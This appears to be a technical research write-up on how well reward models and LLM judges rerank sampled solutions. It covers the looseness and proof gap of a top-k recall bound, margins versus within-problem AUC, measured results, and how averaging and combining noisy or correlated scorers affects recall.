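We need measurements to tell whether real scorers come anywhere near four or five units of noise, but we should first check how much of that requirement comes only from the method of proof.

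### How loose the bound is

With Gaussian noise it's possible to calculate the miss rate exactly. Take one correct solution and N − 1 incorrect ones, all exactly γ below it in latent quality. Let z be the noise of the correct solution in units of σ. Once z is known, each wrong solution outranks the correct one independently of the others, with probability

$$\Phi\left(-\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma} + z\right)\right)$$

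where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The number of wrong solutions that get ahead then follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over z, whose density φ is the standard bell curve, gives the exact miss rate:

$$\Pr[\text{miss}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(z)\, \Pr\left[\mathrm{Bin}\left(N-1,\ \Phi\left(-\left(\tfrac{\gamma}{\sigma}+z\right)\right)\right) \ge k\right] dz$$

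At γ = 0, the formula gives the same miss rate as a random shortlist, as it must. With one correct solution among 100 and ten places on the shortlist, that rate is 90 percent.

The table compares the bound with the exact rate for 100 solutions.

| Margin γ/σ | Bound, k = 1 | Exact, k = 1 | Bound, k = 10 | Exact, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | above 1 (10.4) | 32% | above 1 (1.04) | 4.7% |
| 4 | above 1 (1.81) | 8.5% | 18% | 0.39% |
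| 5 | 19% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.013% |

With a margin of three and a shortlist of ten, the bound is 1.04, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The scorer actually puts the correct solution on the shortlist more than 95 percent of the time. With a margin of five, the bound is informative but about 140 times too high.

Two steps of the proof loosen the bound. First, the Chernoff bound overstates the chance that a single wrong solution ranks ahead of the correct one. With Gaussian noise the exact chance is Φ(−γ/(σ√2)), which at a margin of three is 1.7 percent, compared with the bound's 10.5 percent, so the expected number of wrong solutions ahead is 1.7 rather than 10.4. Second, Markov's inequality turns that expected 1.7 into a miss rate of at most 17 percent for a shortlist of ten, while the true rate is 4.7 percent.

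Markov's inequality would be exact if X were always either 0 or k. The real distribution is less extreme, but wrong solutions still tend to outscore the correct one in groups. At a margin of three, at least one does so 32 percent of the time, and when that happens about five do on average. This is because all 99 comparisons involve the same correct solution, so a single low draw for s* lowers its score in every comparison.

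The comparisons are not independent, even though the noise terms are. If the comparisons were independent, 99 of them with a success probability of 1.7 percent each would produce ten or more successes less than once in 100,000 trials. The true rate is several thousand times higher.

A rough calculation explains the exact figures. Among 99 wrong solutions with equal latent quality, the tenth-highest score is typically about 1.3σ above that quality. The correct solution needs about 1.65σ more to beat that score 95 percent of the time, because its own score is also noisy. The total margin is about 3.0σ, while the bound requires 4.6σ. For k = 1, the exact margin is 4.3σ and the bound gives 5.5σ. For 10,000 solutions with a shortlist of ten, the exact margin is 4.8σ and the bound gives 6.3σ. So the bound can be very inaccurate as a probability and still overstate the necessary margin by only one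 or two σ.

### Why equal gaps are the worst case

Placing every wrong solution exactly γ below the correct one is the least favourable arrangement that the margin allows. This result goes back to work on the general selection problem. *On a Generalized Goal in Fixed-Sample Ranking and Selection Problems* (Mahamunulu, 1966) considers an experimenter who selects a fixed number of options and wants at least c of the t best among them. Top-k recall is the case c = 1, with the correct solutions as the t best.

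Mahamunulu first simplifies the condition for success. For c = 1, the selection succeeds exactly when the highest-scored good option beats the k-th highest score among the rest. Raising the latent quality of one bad option, with everything else fixed, can raise but never lower the score to beat, so the probability of success can only fall. Lowering the latent quality of a good option has the same effect. The worst case under a given margin is therefore the one in which every bad option's latent quality is as high as the margin allows. *Ranking and Selection with Covariates for Personalized Decision Making* (2017) uses the standard name for such a case, the "least favorable configuration", and notes that for many selection procedures it is the case of equal gaps.

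If the noise is independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the margin is at least γ, then the miss rate is at most the figure in the table's exact columns, whatever the other latent qualities are. Additional correct solutions cannot raise it either. Someone who trusts the Gaussian assumption can therefore use these figures as guarantees and ignore the looser bound. The bound remains useful for noise that is sub-Gaussian but not Gaussian, where the exact figures may not hold.

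Even an exact worst case is usually too pessimistic about a particular pool. Chen (2007) notes in *Indifference-Zone Subset Selection Procedures* that experimenters rarely meet the least favourable configuration in practice, so methods built around it take more measurements than necessary. A typical pool of sampled solutions is also easier than the worst case, because only some of its wrong solutions are nearly right. The others are far from right and have little chance of reaching the shortlist.

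### The best correct solution, or any correct solution

In their theorem, Wang and colleagues conclude that s*, which they call the best correct solution, is missing from the top k with probability at most (N − 1)e^{−γ²/(4σ²)}/k. Their proof doesn't quite establish this, because X counts only the incorrect solutions that outrank s*, and other correct solutions can also push s* out of the top k.

Suppose 20 of 100 solutions are correct, all 20 have the same latent quality, and the margin is so large that no wrong solution ever ranks ahead of a correct one. Then X is always zero and the bound is practically zero. But the shortlist has only ten places, and the 20 correct solutions are equally likely to fill them, so each one, including s*, misses the shortlist half the time.

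The error is in the last step of the published proof. If s* is not in the top k, then at least k solutions outrank it. The proof then assumes that all k are incorrect, but some of them may be correct.

One way to repair the statement is to keep its assumptions but weaken the conclusion to "at least one correct solution is in the top k", as in the proof above. The other is to assume that s* lies at least γ above every other solution, correct or not, which preserves the original conclusion. All N − 1 competitors then have the required gap, and the original argument holds if X counts all of them. The two versions are the same when s* is the only correct solution in the pool.

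The weaker conclusion is enough for most uses of a reranker, since top-k recall requires only that some correct solution reach the top k. But if a user wants a particular correct solution, such as the fastest of several working programs or the clearest of several valid proofs, a pool with many good alternatives makes it harder to find.

### Several correct solutions

Other correct solutions make it harder for s* itself to reach the top k, but they help greatly when any correct solution will do, because a miss then requires all of them to fall outside the shortlist. Under the Gaussian model, with a margin of three, 100 solutions and a shortlist of ten, the miss rate is 4.7 percent with one correct solution, about 0.24 percent with two of equal latent quality, and below one in a million with five.

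Wang and colleagues' bound doesn't register any of this. They treat the case of m correct solutions, each with the margin γ, by defining a separate count X_j of wrong solutions ahead of the j-th correct one. A miss requires every X_j to be at least k, and the probability that all of these events happen is no larger than the probability of any single one. This gives

$$\Pr[\text{miss}] \le \min_j \Pr[X_j \ge k] \le \frac{N-1}{k}\, e^{-\gamma^2/(4\sigma^2)}$$

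which is the old bound again. The minimum picks out one correct solution and discards the rest. Replacing N − 1 with the actual number of wrong solutions, N − m, helps only a little when m is small. Wang and colleagues do add that the true probability is even smaller with several correct solutions, and credit this to a union bound. But a union bound limits the chance that at least one of several events happens, whereas here all of them must.

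A bound that improves with m has to use the independence of the correct solutions' noise. One way is to choose a number a between 0 and γ and ask what a miss requires. If at least one correct solution has noise above −a, its score lies more than γ − a above the latent quality of the best wrong solution. To keep it off the shortlist along with all the other correct ones, at least k wrong solutions would need noise of γ − a or more. So in any miss, either all m correct solutions have noise of −a or less, or at least k wrong ones have noise of γ − a or more. The tail bound for a single noise term then gives

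$$\Pr[\text{miss}] \le e^{-m a^2/(2\sigma^2)} + \Pr\left[\mathrm{Bin}\left(N-m,\ e^{-(\gamma-a)^2/(2\sigma^2)}\right) \ge k\right]$$

The first term shrinks exponentially as m grows. The second can now be bounded without Markov's inequality, because each wrong solution is compared with a fixed level and these comparisons are independent. With 100 solutions, ten of them correct, a shortlist of ten, γ = 4σ and a = σ, the first term is e^{−5}, or 0.7 percent. Each of the 90 wrong solutions reaches the fixed level with a probability of at most 1.1 percent, and the second term, the chance that ten or more reach it, is below one in ten million. The miss rate is therefore at most 0.7 percent, compared with 18 percent under the original bound.

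The sharper bound's gain depends on assuming that noise is independent across correct solutions. If all ten correct solutions shared the same noise, perhaps because they were near-copies, a bad draw would lower all their scores together, and having ten would help no more than having one. The sharper bound would then fail, but Wang and colleagues' bound would still hold because its proof never uses this independence.

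## The margin between correct and incorrect solutions

For a shortlist of ten from 100 solutions and a miss rate of 5 percent, the bound on top-k recall requires a margin of 4.6 units of noise, and the exact Gaussian calculation requires 3.0. It is hard to check whether real scorers reach these margins, because nobody can observe latent quality directly. A typical pool also may not have a margin at all.

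### A margin belongs to a problem and a pool

Wang and colleagues compare the best correct solution with the best incorrect one in the same pool. The largest γ that satisfies their assumption is therefore

$$\gamma = \max_{s\ \text{correct}} \mu(s) - \max_{s\ \text{incorrect}} \mu(s)$$

and the theorem applies only if this difference is positive.

If we treat the scores of the five solutions to the cable-package problem as latent qualities, the best correct solution, B, has 0.97. Without solution A, the best incorrect solution would be C with 0.41, and the margin would be 0.56. Adding A, which is incorrect and has 0.999, changes the margin to −0.029, even though the scorer and the problem are the same. Replacing A's score with the 0.0015 that the generative scorer gave it restores the margin to 0.56. A scorer's margin is therefore meaningful only for a specified problem and pool of solutions.

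Adding incorrect solutions can shrink the margin but not widen it, because the highest score among them can't fall as the set grows. Sampling more solutions may also add a higher-scoring correct one, which would widen the margin, but on a hard problem nearly all of the added solutions are wrong.

Discriminative ORMs raise a further difficulty because the modeller chooses how much of each score to count as noise. If the modeller counts none, latent quality is just the score, and the margin is positive exactly when the top-ranked solution is correct. The margin assumption then amounts to assuming that best-of-N succeeds, so the theorem adds nothing. With a generative scorer, the modeller can at least test the choice by scoring the same solution repeatedly and measuring how much the scores vary.

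### Pools with little or no margin

Nearly correct solutions are an obvious risk for a reranker. In Python, `7/2` is 3.5 and `7//2` is 3, so one missing character can make a program fail. `int(x/2)` and `x//2` agree for positive numbers but differ for negative odd ones. Orlanski and colleagues examined programs that their ORM had ranked in the top 16 of 128 but that failed the first test. Loops that run while a list has elements were 46 times as common in these programs as in correct ones, and code that removes items from a list while looping over it was 22 times as common. Such patterns are strong evidence of a bug, but they hardly affected the ORM's ranking. On CodeContests, programs with `/` in place of `//` made up 2.9 percent of all candidates and 3.4 percent of the top 16.

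Orlanski and colleagues also report that programs removed by tests had an average rank of 65 out of 128, compared with 97 for programs with syntax errors, and conclude that the former were ranked about 31 places too high. This is weaker evidence than the bug patterns, because a rank of 65 is the middle of the list, and when ten tests remove 90 to 97 percent of the candidates, as they did on CodeContests, the removed programs average close to the middle however good the scorer is. The bug patterns show the ORM giving nearly the same score to programs that differ in correctness. If two programs have almost equal latent quality, γ is close to zero and reducing the noise won't help much.

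The margin can also disappear when a flawed solution is labeled correct. On the cable-package problem, a solution that takes 40 percent off Hulu and nothing off Disney Plus gets 26 dollars for streaming and 34 dollars saved. This false positive passes the oracle check, but a scorer that detects the error will give it a low score. If the pool also contains a sound solution, the low score does no harm, because γ depends only on the highest-scoring correct solution. If the false positive is the only solution labeled correct, however, the margin is probably negative, and a scorer that is better at detecting errors makes it more negative.

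Presentation also affects the margin. A pool might contain a correct solution that consists of one line, "60 − 26 = 34", and a wrong one that explains every step neatly but misreads a single word. If fuller explanations were more often correct in the training data, an ORM could learn to score them higher. That preference is part of μ, and in this pool it would favor the wrong solution.

### From the margin to AUC

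To compare the theorem with experiments, we need a quantity that researchers can compute from scores and labels. The usual one is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. An ROC curve describes what happens when someone accepts every solution above a threshold and gradually lowers the threshold. It plots the share of correct solutions accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted. The area under the curve equals the probability that a random correct solution outscores a random incorrect one. For reranking, both solutions have to answer the same problem, which gives the within-problem AUC. Dughmi and colleagues write it as

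$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(R > R') + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(R = R')$$

where R is the score of a random correct solution and R′ the score of a random incorrect one, with ties counted as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Now suppose that all correct solutions to a problem share one latent quality, that all incorrect ones share another, lower by γ, and that the noise is Gaussian. A wrong solution then outscores a correct one with probability Φ(−γ/(σ√2)), so

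$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \frac{\gamma}{\sigma} = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

The theorem's margin of 4.6 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.9994, and the exact requirement of 3.0 corresponds to about 0.98.

This conversion counts any spread in latent quality as noise. Solutions differ in how convincing they are, and if latent quality varies within each group with standard deviation τ, the formula returns the average gap divided by √(σ² + τ²) instead of σ. The theorem's γ/σ uses the best incorrect solution rather than the average, and divides by the noise alone. A scorer with almost no noise could therefore have a fairly high AUC but a negative margin if it badly overrates a few wrong solutions.

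The AUC also limits the miss rate without any assumption about latent quality or Gaussian noise. If a pool has one correct solution and 99 wrong ones, the expected number of wrong solutions ahead of the correct one is 99 × (1 − AUC), apart from ties. By Markov's inequality, the chance that at least ten are ahead is no more than a tenth of that:

$$\Pr[\text{miss}] \le \frac{99\,(1 - \text{AUC})}{10}$$

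An AUC of 0.995 therefore guarantees a miss rate of at most 5 percent. This threshold is lower than the theorem's 0.9994 because deriving it doesn't require the Chernoff bound.

### What researchers have measured

Dughmi and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for every problem in two experiments. For mathematics, they used 60 problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and sampled 512 solutions to each from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model. At least one solution was correct for 27 of the problems. They used a process reward model as an ORM by taking its score for the last step as the score for the whole solution. The mean AUC was 0.597, and the middle half of the AUCs lay between 0.443 and 0.785. The reward model did better than chance on 70 percent of the 27 problems.

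The coding experiment used medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B generated the programs, and CodeScaler-8B, a reward model for programs, scored them. On the 83 problems with at least one correct program, the mean AUC was 0.865 and the median was 0.915. The middle half of the AUCs ranged from 0.779 to 0.980, and 96 percent of them were above chance.

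Iyengar measured software repair on SWE-bench Verified, using public data with 22 attempts by one agent on each of 492 tasks. A language model scored each patch, without running it, by giving a probability of "yes". The scores had a within-problem AUC of 0.75.

The table expresses these results as margins and as the top-10 recall that the Gaussian model predicts when one of the 100 solutions in a pool is correct.

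| Setting | AUC | Implied γ/σ | Top-10 recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, lower quartile | 0.443 | −0.20 | 7% |
| Random scores | 0.5 | 0 | 10% |
| HMMT, median | 0.609 | 0.39 | 19% |
| SWE-bench Verified, within problems | 0.75 | 0.95 | 37% |
| LiveCodeBench, lower quartile | 0.779 | 1.09 | 42% |
| HMMT, upper quartile | 0.785 | 1.12 | 43% |
| LiveCodeBench, median | 0.915 | 1.94 | 74% |
| LiveCodeBench, upper quartile | 0.980 | 2.90 | 94% |
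| Exact requirement for a 5% miss rate | 0.983 | 3.0 | 95% |
| Theorem's requirement for a 5% miss rate | 0.9994 | 4.6 | 99.9% |

Only about the best quarter of the coding problems come close to the exact requirement. The typical competition-maths problem falls far short of it, with an implied margin of less than half a unit of noise. At these values the theorem's bound is far above 1, so it places no limit on the miss rate.

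The scorers are still useful. At an AUC of 0.75, about 25 of the 99 wrong solutions outscore the correct one on average, but the correct one still reaches the top ten 37 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a random shortlist. It ranks first about 8 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent by chance.

At least one correct solution is much more likely to reach the top 10 when the pool contains several. If three of the 100 are correct, the Gaussian model with an AUC of 0.75 predicts a top-10 recall of about 74 percent, compared with 27 percent for a random shortlist. With ten correct solutions, recall rises to about 99 percent, compared with 67 percent for a random shortlist. These predictions assume that the noise in the correct solutions' scores is independent. The agent in Iyengar's data solved a task 32.5 percent of the time on average, so many of its pools contained several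 correct patches and were much easier cases than a pool with one correct solution in 100.

The AUC for an individual HMMT problem is unreliable when few of its 512 solutions are correct. If only one is correct, the AUC is the share of wrong solutions ranked below it, and random scores could produce any value from 0 to 1. With five correct solutions, random scores still give an AUC with a standard deviation of about 0.13. Luck may therefore explain some of the very high values, as well as some of the low values among the eight problems that were not above chance. The comparison between maths and coding also doesn't isolate the effect of subject, since the generator and the scorer both changed.

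### Why pooled AUC is misleading

Many papers calculate a single AUC from all their solutions, pooled across problems. On Iyengar's software tasks, the pooled AUC is 0.79, against 0.75 within problems, because the scorer tends to give higher scores to patches for easier tasks. The correlation between a task's mean score and its solve rate is 0.59. A random correct patch probably comes from an easier task than a random incorrect one, so the scorer can rank the two correctly from task difficulty alone. This doesn't help a reranker, which only compares solutions to the same problem.

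*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) constructs an extreme case with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the first question are correct, and all ten score 1. One response to the second question is correct, and all ten score 0. Of the 100 ways to pair a correct response with an incorrect one, the correct response scores higher in 81, lower in one, and the same in 18, so the pooled AUC is 0.9. Within each question, the AUC is 0.5 because every response has the same score. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about a model's confidence in its own answers, and evaluates confidence by the share of same-question pairs in which the model is more confident in the correct response.

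The more problems a data set has, the less its pooled AUC depends on comparisons between solutions to the same problem, which are the ones that matter for reranking. With 492 tasks and equally many attempts on each, at most about one in 500 of the pairs in the pooled AUC compares two attempts at the same task. *UniScale* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.8067 over 105,840 solutions and infers that the scores are a reliable signal for ranking and selection. But those solutions answer 210 questions and come from 168 configurations of the system. The scorer may well rank solutions to the same question reliably, but a pooled AUC can't establish that.

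Pooling can also make a scorer look worse. An ORM trained with a pairwise loss, like that of Orlanski and colleagues, can score one problem's solutions between 0.2 and 0.3 and another's between 0.7 and 0.8. It could rank solutions perfectly within every problem and still have a mediocre pooled AUC.

### Equal AUC, different recall

The within-problem AUC weighs the whole ranking equally, from top to bottom, whereas top-k recall depends only on who gets the first k places. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for a single problem the accuracy of best-of-N depends only on how often the generator is correct and on the shape of the ROC curve. The area under the curve is enough only when N = 2. In that case the gain over a single sample is

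$$2p(1-p)\left(\text{AUC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where p is the probability that one solution is correct. With p = 0.3 and an AUC of 0.75, taking the better-scored of two solutions raises accuracy from 30 to 40.5 percent. For larger N, scorers with the same AUC can give different results.

The difference can be very large. The hypothetical scorers below each have an AUC of about 0.75 on pools of 100 solutions with one correct solution.

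| What the scorer does | Top-10 recall |
|---|---|
| Puts the correct solution first half the time, and in a random place otherwise | 55% |
| Gives Gaussian scores with γ/σ = 0.95 | 37% |
| Puts 50 wrong solutions last and orders the rest at random | 20% |
| Always puts the correct solution 26th | 0% |

The recall figures calculated from measured AUCs depend heavily on the Gaussian assumption. Even an AUC of 0.90 is compatible with a top-10 recall of zero, if the scorer always ranks the same ten wrong solutions first and the correct one eleventh. An evaluation of a reranker should therefore report top-k recall at the k people will use. Dughmi and colleagues plot it for both of their experiments, and average recall across problems was above the random baseline even for maths.

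### Monotonicity, a weaker assumption

Since many pools have no margin, Dughmi and colleagues assume something weaker. Let h(r) be the probability that a solution with score r is correct, for one particular problem. They require that h never falls as r rises:

$$r_1 \le r_2 \;\Rightarrow\; h(r_1) \le h(r_2)$$

Monotonicity allows some wrong solutions to score higher than every correct one. It doesn't require a score of 0.8 to mean an 80 percent chance of being correct, and h can be completely different for the next problem. Monotonicity follows if the noise is Gaussian and every correct solution has a higher latent quality than every incorrect one. It can also hold when the latent qualities overlap, as long as the proportion of correct solutions rises with latent quality.

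Monotonicity is enough to justify keeping the top k. If the solutions are independent draws, then given their scores, the chance that a shortlist contains no correct solution is the product of 1 − h(r) over its members. The k highest scores have the highest values of h, so no other shortlist of k solutions chosen by score has a smaller product. Top-k recall is therefore at least pass@k. Monotonicity also makes the ROC curve concave when there are no ties, and Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N accuracy never falls as N grows if the curve is concave.

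Monotonicity is a weaker and more plausible assumption than the margin theorem's condition, which measured AUCs suggest is rarely met. But it doesn't give a number as the theorem does, only a direction. A scorer that assigns random numbers satisfies monotonicity, since h is then constant, so monotonicity alone doesn't guarantee that recall will be better than random.

The assumption that h never falls can also fail. It implies a within-problem AUC of at least 0.5, so HMMT problems with lower values count against it, except where the value is low by chance because there are few correct solutions. Dughmi and colleagues support the assumption with a graph in which the share of correct solutions declines steadily with rank, but the graph averages over problems, and an average can decline steadily even if the ranking is reversed on a quarter of them. An AUC above 0.5 isn't sufficient evidence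 either, because a scorer can rank most solutions sensibly and still put a few wrong ones at the top.

### Why some assumption is necessary

Dughmi and colleagues show that a search method that assumes nothing about how scores relate to correctness sometimes needs many more oracle checks. For example, if the scores take 100 different values and only solutions with one particular score, say 0.37, are correct, someone who knows this can sample until a solution scores 0.37 and run the oracle check once. Someone who doesn't know has to try one value after another and use a check on every wrong guess.

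Their theorem measures this difficulty with the centered star number. This is the size of the largest set of score values in which, under the assumptions, any one value could be the only one in the set that correct solutions have. With no assumptions, the number has no limit, because correct solutions could have any score. If the only possible rule is "correct above some unknown threshold", the number is 1, because whenever the lower of two scores passes the threshold, the higher does too, so the lower can't be the only correct one.

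Write 𝔰₀ for the centered star number and J* for the lowest expected cost that someone who knew h and the distribution of scores could achieve. As before, c_rew is the cost of a scored sample and c_ver that of an oracle check. For any search method that stops only once a solution passes the check, there is some problem on which its expected cost is at least

$$\frac{1}{4}\,\min\left\{\mathfrak{s}_0,\ \frac{c_{\text{ver}}}{c_{\text{rew}}}\right\} J^{*}$$

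If a check takes 50 times the resources of a sample, then without any assumption every method has a problem on which it uses at least 12.5 times the resources necessary. When a check takes at least as many resources as a sample, Dughmi and colleagues also give a method that uses at most 6J* times that minimum. The star number therefore measures the difficulty up to a constant factor. These two results apply when the score completely determines correctness. For probabilities that rise with the score, they prove that an adaptive search stays within a constant factor of J*.

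The theorem shows that some structure is necessary, but it doesn't have to be monotonicity in the usual direction. A scorer known to rank backwards would be just as useful as one known to rank forwards, since one could read the list from the bottom. If a single score threshold separates correct from wrong solutions but the direction is unknown, the star number rises only from 1 to 2, and checking solutions from both ends of the list is enough. A wrong solution like A fits neither direction, because it outscores correct solutions that outscore other wrong ones.

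## Independent, shared and heavy-tailed ranking noise

For a given margin, a scorer ranks better when its scores are less noisy. Scoring each solution several times and averaging the results reduces only the errors that vary between scorings. The distribution of the noise also matters, because a few very large errors harm the top of a ranking more than many small ones.

### Noise in a scorer that never changes its score

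A discriminative ORM always gives the same solution the same score, so whether a correct solution in a fixed pool reaches the top k is also fixed. The randomness comes from the language model that writes the solutions. Suppose the model misreads the cable-package problem as solution A does in one attempt out of ten, and the scorer overrates half of the ways of wording that misreading. Each solution then has a 5 percent chance of being an overrated mistake, and about 23 percent of five-solution pools contain at least one. The miss rate for such a scorer is therefore calculated over the pools that the model could have written.

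To fit this into the noise model, we can let the latent quality μ be the average score of all solutions of one kind, such as those with the same misreading. The noise is then how far a particular wording scores above or below that average. Since the language model writes each solution without seeing the others, these deviations are independent for solutions of the same kind. They are not independent when one solution is an edited version of another.

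Generative scorers add a second source of noise because their scores for the same response vary between calls. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured this by having two small OpenAI models grade the same responses 50 times. Differences between repeated gradings made up 44.7 percent of the variance in scores. The standard deviation between gradings was about 0.6 points, while competing responses were only 0.19 to 0.36 points apart on average. Averaging about 22 gradings per response would make a 0.36-point gap twice the standard deviation of the measured difference. A 0.19-point gap would require about 80.

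### What averaging removes

Write the j-th score of a solution as

$$R_j(s) = \mu(s) + b(s) + e_j(s)$$

where b(s) is the error that returns every time the scorer sees this solution and e_j(s) is the error of one call. Their variances are σ²_shared and σ²_independent. The average of n scores has the error variance

$$\sigma^2_{\text{shared}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{independent}}}{n}$$

A discriminative scorer has no independent part, so averaging repeated scores gains nothing.

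This example uses a margin of 2 and a generative scorer with a shared variance of 0.36 and an independent variance of 0.64, so σ = 1 for a single score. The table gives the recall that the Gaussian model predicts for one correct solution among 100, if b(s) varies independently between solutions.

| Scores averaged | Error variance | γ/σ | Top-1 recall | Top-10 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 32% | 75% |
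| 4 | 0.52 | 2.8 | 60% | 93% |
| 16 | 0.40 | 3.2 | 73% | 97% |
| Unlimited | 0.36 | 3.3 | 78% | 98% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few scores. After 32 checks, the default number in Zhang and colleagues' generative scorer, the independent part of the error has shrunk to 0.02, and more checks would barely reduce it further. If all of the error were independent, four scores would be enough to raise γ/σ to 4 and top-1 recall to 92 percent.

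Errors can also be common to several solutions. If a scorer overrates every solution to an easy problem by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but an error shared only by the wrong solutions can change it. With a margin of 3σ and independent noise, at least one of 99 wrong solutions outscores the correct one 32 percent of the time. If the 99 shared a single noise value, either all or none of them would outscore it, and all of them would do so only 1.7 percent of the time. In those cases the correct solution would rank last, so a shortlist of ten would miss it just as a shortlist of one would.

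### How often judges make the same mistake

The natural way to reduce b(s) is to use a different scorer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how well this works with nine language models from seven companies. Each model judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it, and the majority answer from 100 human annotators counted as correct.

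If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the average of n judges is only as good as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

This is the variance formula again, with ρ as the shared fraction of the variance. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39 on the main data set, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the items, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed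 at most 11 percent of the accuracy gap, even with access to the right answers.

These figures probably overstate the problem for reranking. The human annotators disagreed moderately or strongly on two-thirds of the items, and when the official answer is debatable, nine judges can share an "error" by agreeing on the other defensible answer. Debatable answers can't be the whole explanation, since Kohli reports an effective number of 5.8 for the human annotators on the same data set. The correlations also compare errors across different items, whereas reranking depends on whether judges make the same mistakes among solutions to one problem.

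Other panels give similar numbers. *SynthAVE* (2026) labelled products for online shops with 21 combinations of model and prompt, which were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. The panel still outperformed each of its members. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Retraining the same scorer with a new seed is therefore a poor way to get independent scores.

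Iyengar's data come from sampled solutions, which are closer to what a reranker faces. Eight language models, acting as judges, accepted or rejected solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The judges accepted wrong answers about half the time on average, so if their errors had been independent, only about 15 percent of the wrong answers would have been accepted by six or more.

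### When more votes lower precision

Iyengar then simulated a system that calls a randomly chosen judge several times, accepts an answer if most calls accept it, and submits one of the accepted answers at random. Going from one call to nine changed the success rate on MATH-500 by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it added 1.2 points with four solutions per question, 3.3 points with 16 and 4.8 points with 64.

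To explain the difference, Iyengar gives every answer a number q, the probability that one call accepts it. Given q, the calls are independent. The majority of n calls, with n odd, accepts the answer with probability

$$B_n(q) = \Pr\left[\mathrm{Bin}(n, q) > n/2\right]$$

which moves towards 1 when q is above one half and towards 0 when q is below it. A majority vote therefore amplifies whatever most calls would say. If a wrong answer fools 75 percent of calls, a large enough vote will accept it almost every time.

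Let T_n be the share of correct answers that the vote accepts and F_n the share of wrong ones. With p as the probability that a sampled solution is correct, the precision, or share of accepted answers that are correct, is

$$\frac{p\,T_n}{p\,T_n + (1-p)\,F_n} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{F_n}{T_n}}$$

The system can't succeed more often than this, however many solutions it samples. Only F_n/T_n changes with the number of calls, so n calls give lower precision than one call exactly when

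$$\frac{F_n}{F_1} > \frac{T_n}{T_1}$$

In words, voting hurts when it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

Suppose that 60 percent of wrong answers have a q = 0.75 chance of being accepted on each call, and the rest have q = 0.05. A single call accepts 47 percent of wrong answers, and a vote over unlimited calls accepts 60 percent. If 90 percent of correct answers always pass and the others never do, voting doesn't change how many correct answers are accepted. When a fraction p = 0.4 of all answers are correct, voting therefore lowers precision from 56 to 50 percent. If every correct answer has q = 0.6 instead, voting raises their acceptance from 60 to 100 percent. Precision then rises from 46 to 53 percent, even though voting still accepts more wrong answers than a single call.

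On MATH-500, voting over nine calls increased the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2 percent and of correct ones by 2.6 percent, which meets the condition. Precision fell on 61 percent of the problems, but gains on others largely offset the losses, so the average barely changed. On GPQA, the vote accepted 25 percent fewer wrong answers and 7 percent more correct ones, and precision rose on 86 percent of the questions.

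This condition applies to systems that accept or reject answers. A reranker that averages the votes effectively sorts by q, because the average approaches q as the number of calls grows. In the first example, this puts 90 percent of the correct answers ahead of every wrong one, so averaging succeeds where the majority vote got worse. In the second example, wrong answers with q = 0.75 rank above every correct answer with q = 0.6, so more calls make a wrong answer more likely to rank first, even though they improve the majority vote.

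### Combining different scorers

With m equally good scorers and n calls to each, the error variance of the overall average has three parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{common}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{scorer}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{call}}}{mn}$$

The common part is the error that all scorers share, and the scorer part is the error that is specific to each scorer and persists across calls. Suppose that the shared variance of 0.36 in the earlier example consists of 0.16 common to all scorers and 0.20 specific to each. Sixteen calls to one scorer leave a variance of 0.40. Four calls to each of four scorers leave 0.25, which raises top-1 recall from 73 to 92 percent with the same number of calls.

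Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on real solutions in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. The scorers were reward models and language-model judges. Reward models are usually deterministic, so the team got several scores from one scorer by varying its prompt. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct generated the solutions, and the table gives the percentage of problems for which the top-ranked solution was correct. MMLU Pro is a multiple-choice test on many academic subjects.

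| Scores used | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reward model, one score | 94.4 | 58.4 | 81.8 |
| Best reward model, five prompts | 93.2 | 55.3 | 82.5 |
| Five best reward models | 95.4 | 64.1 | 87.3 |
| Best judge, one score | 90.2 | 61.1 | 79.5 |
| Best judge, five prompts | 88.1 | 57.2 | 80.8 |
| Five best judges | 93.4 | 65.2 | 85.4 |

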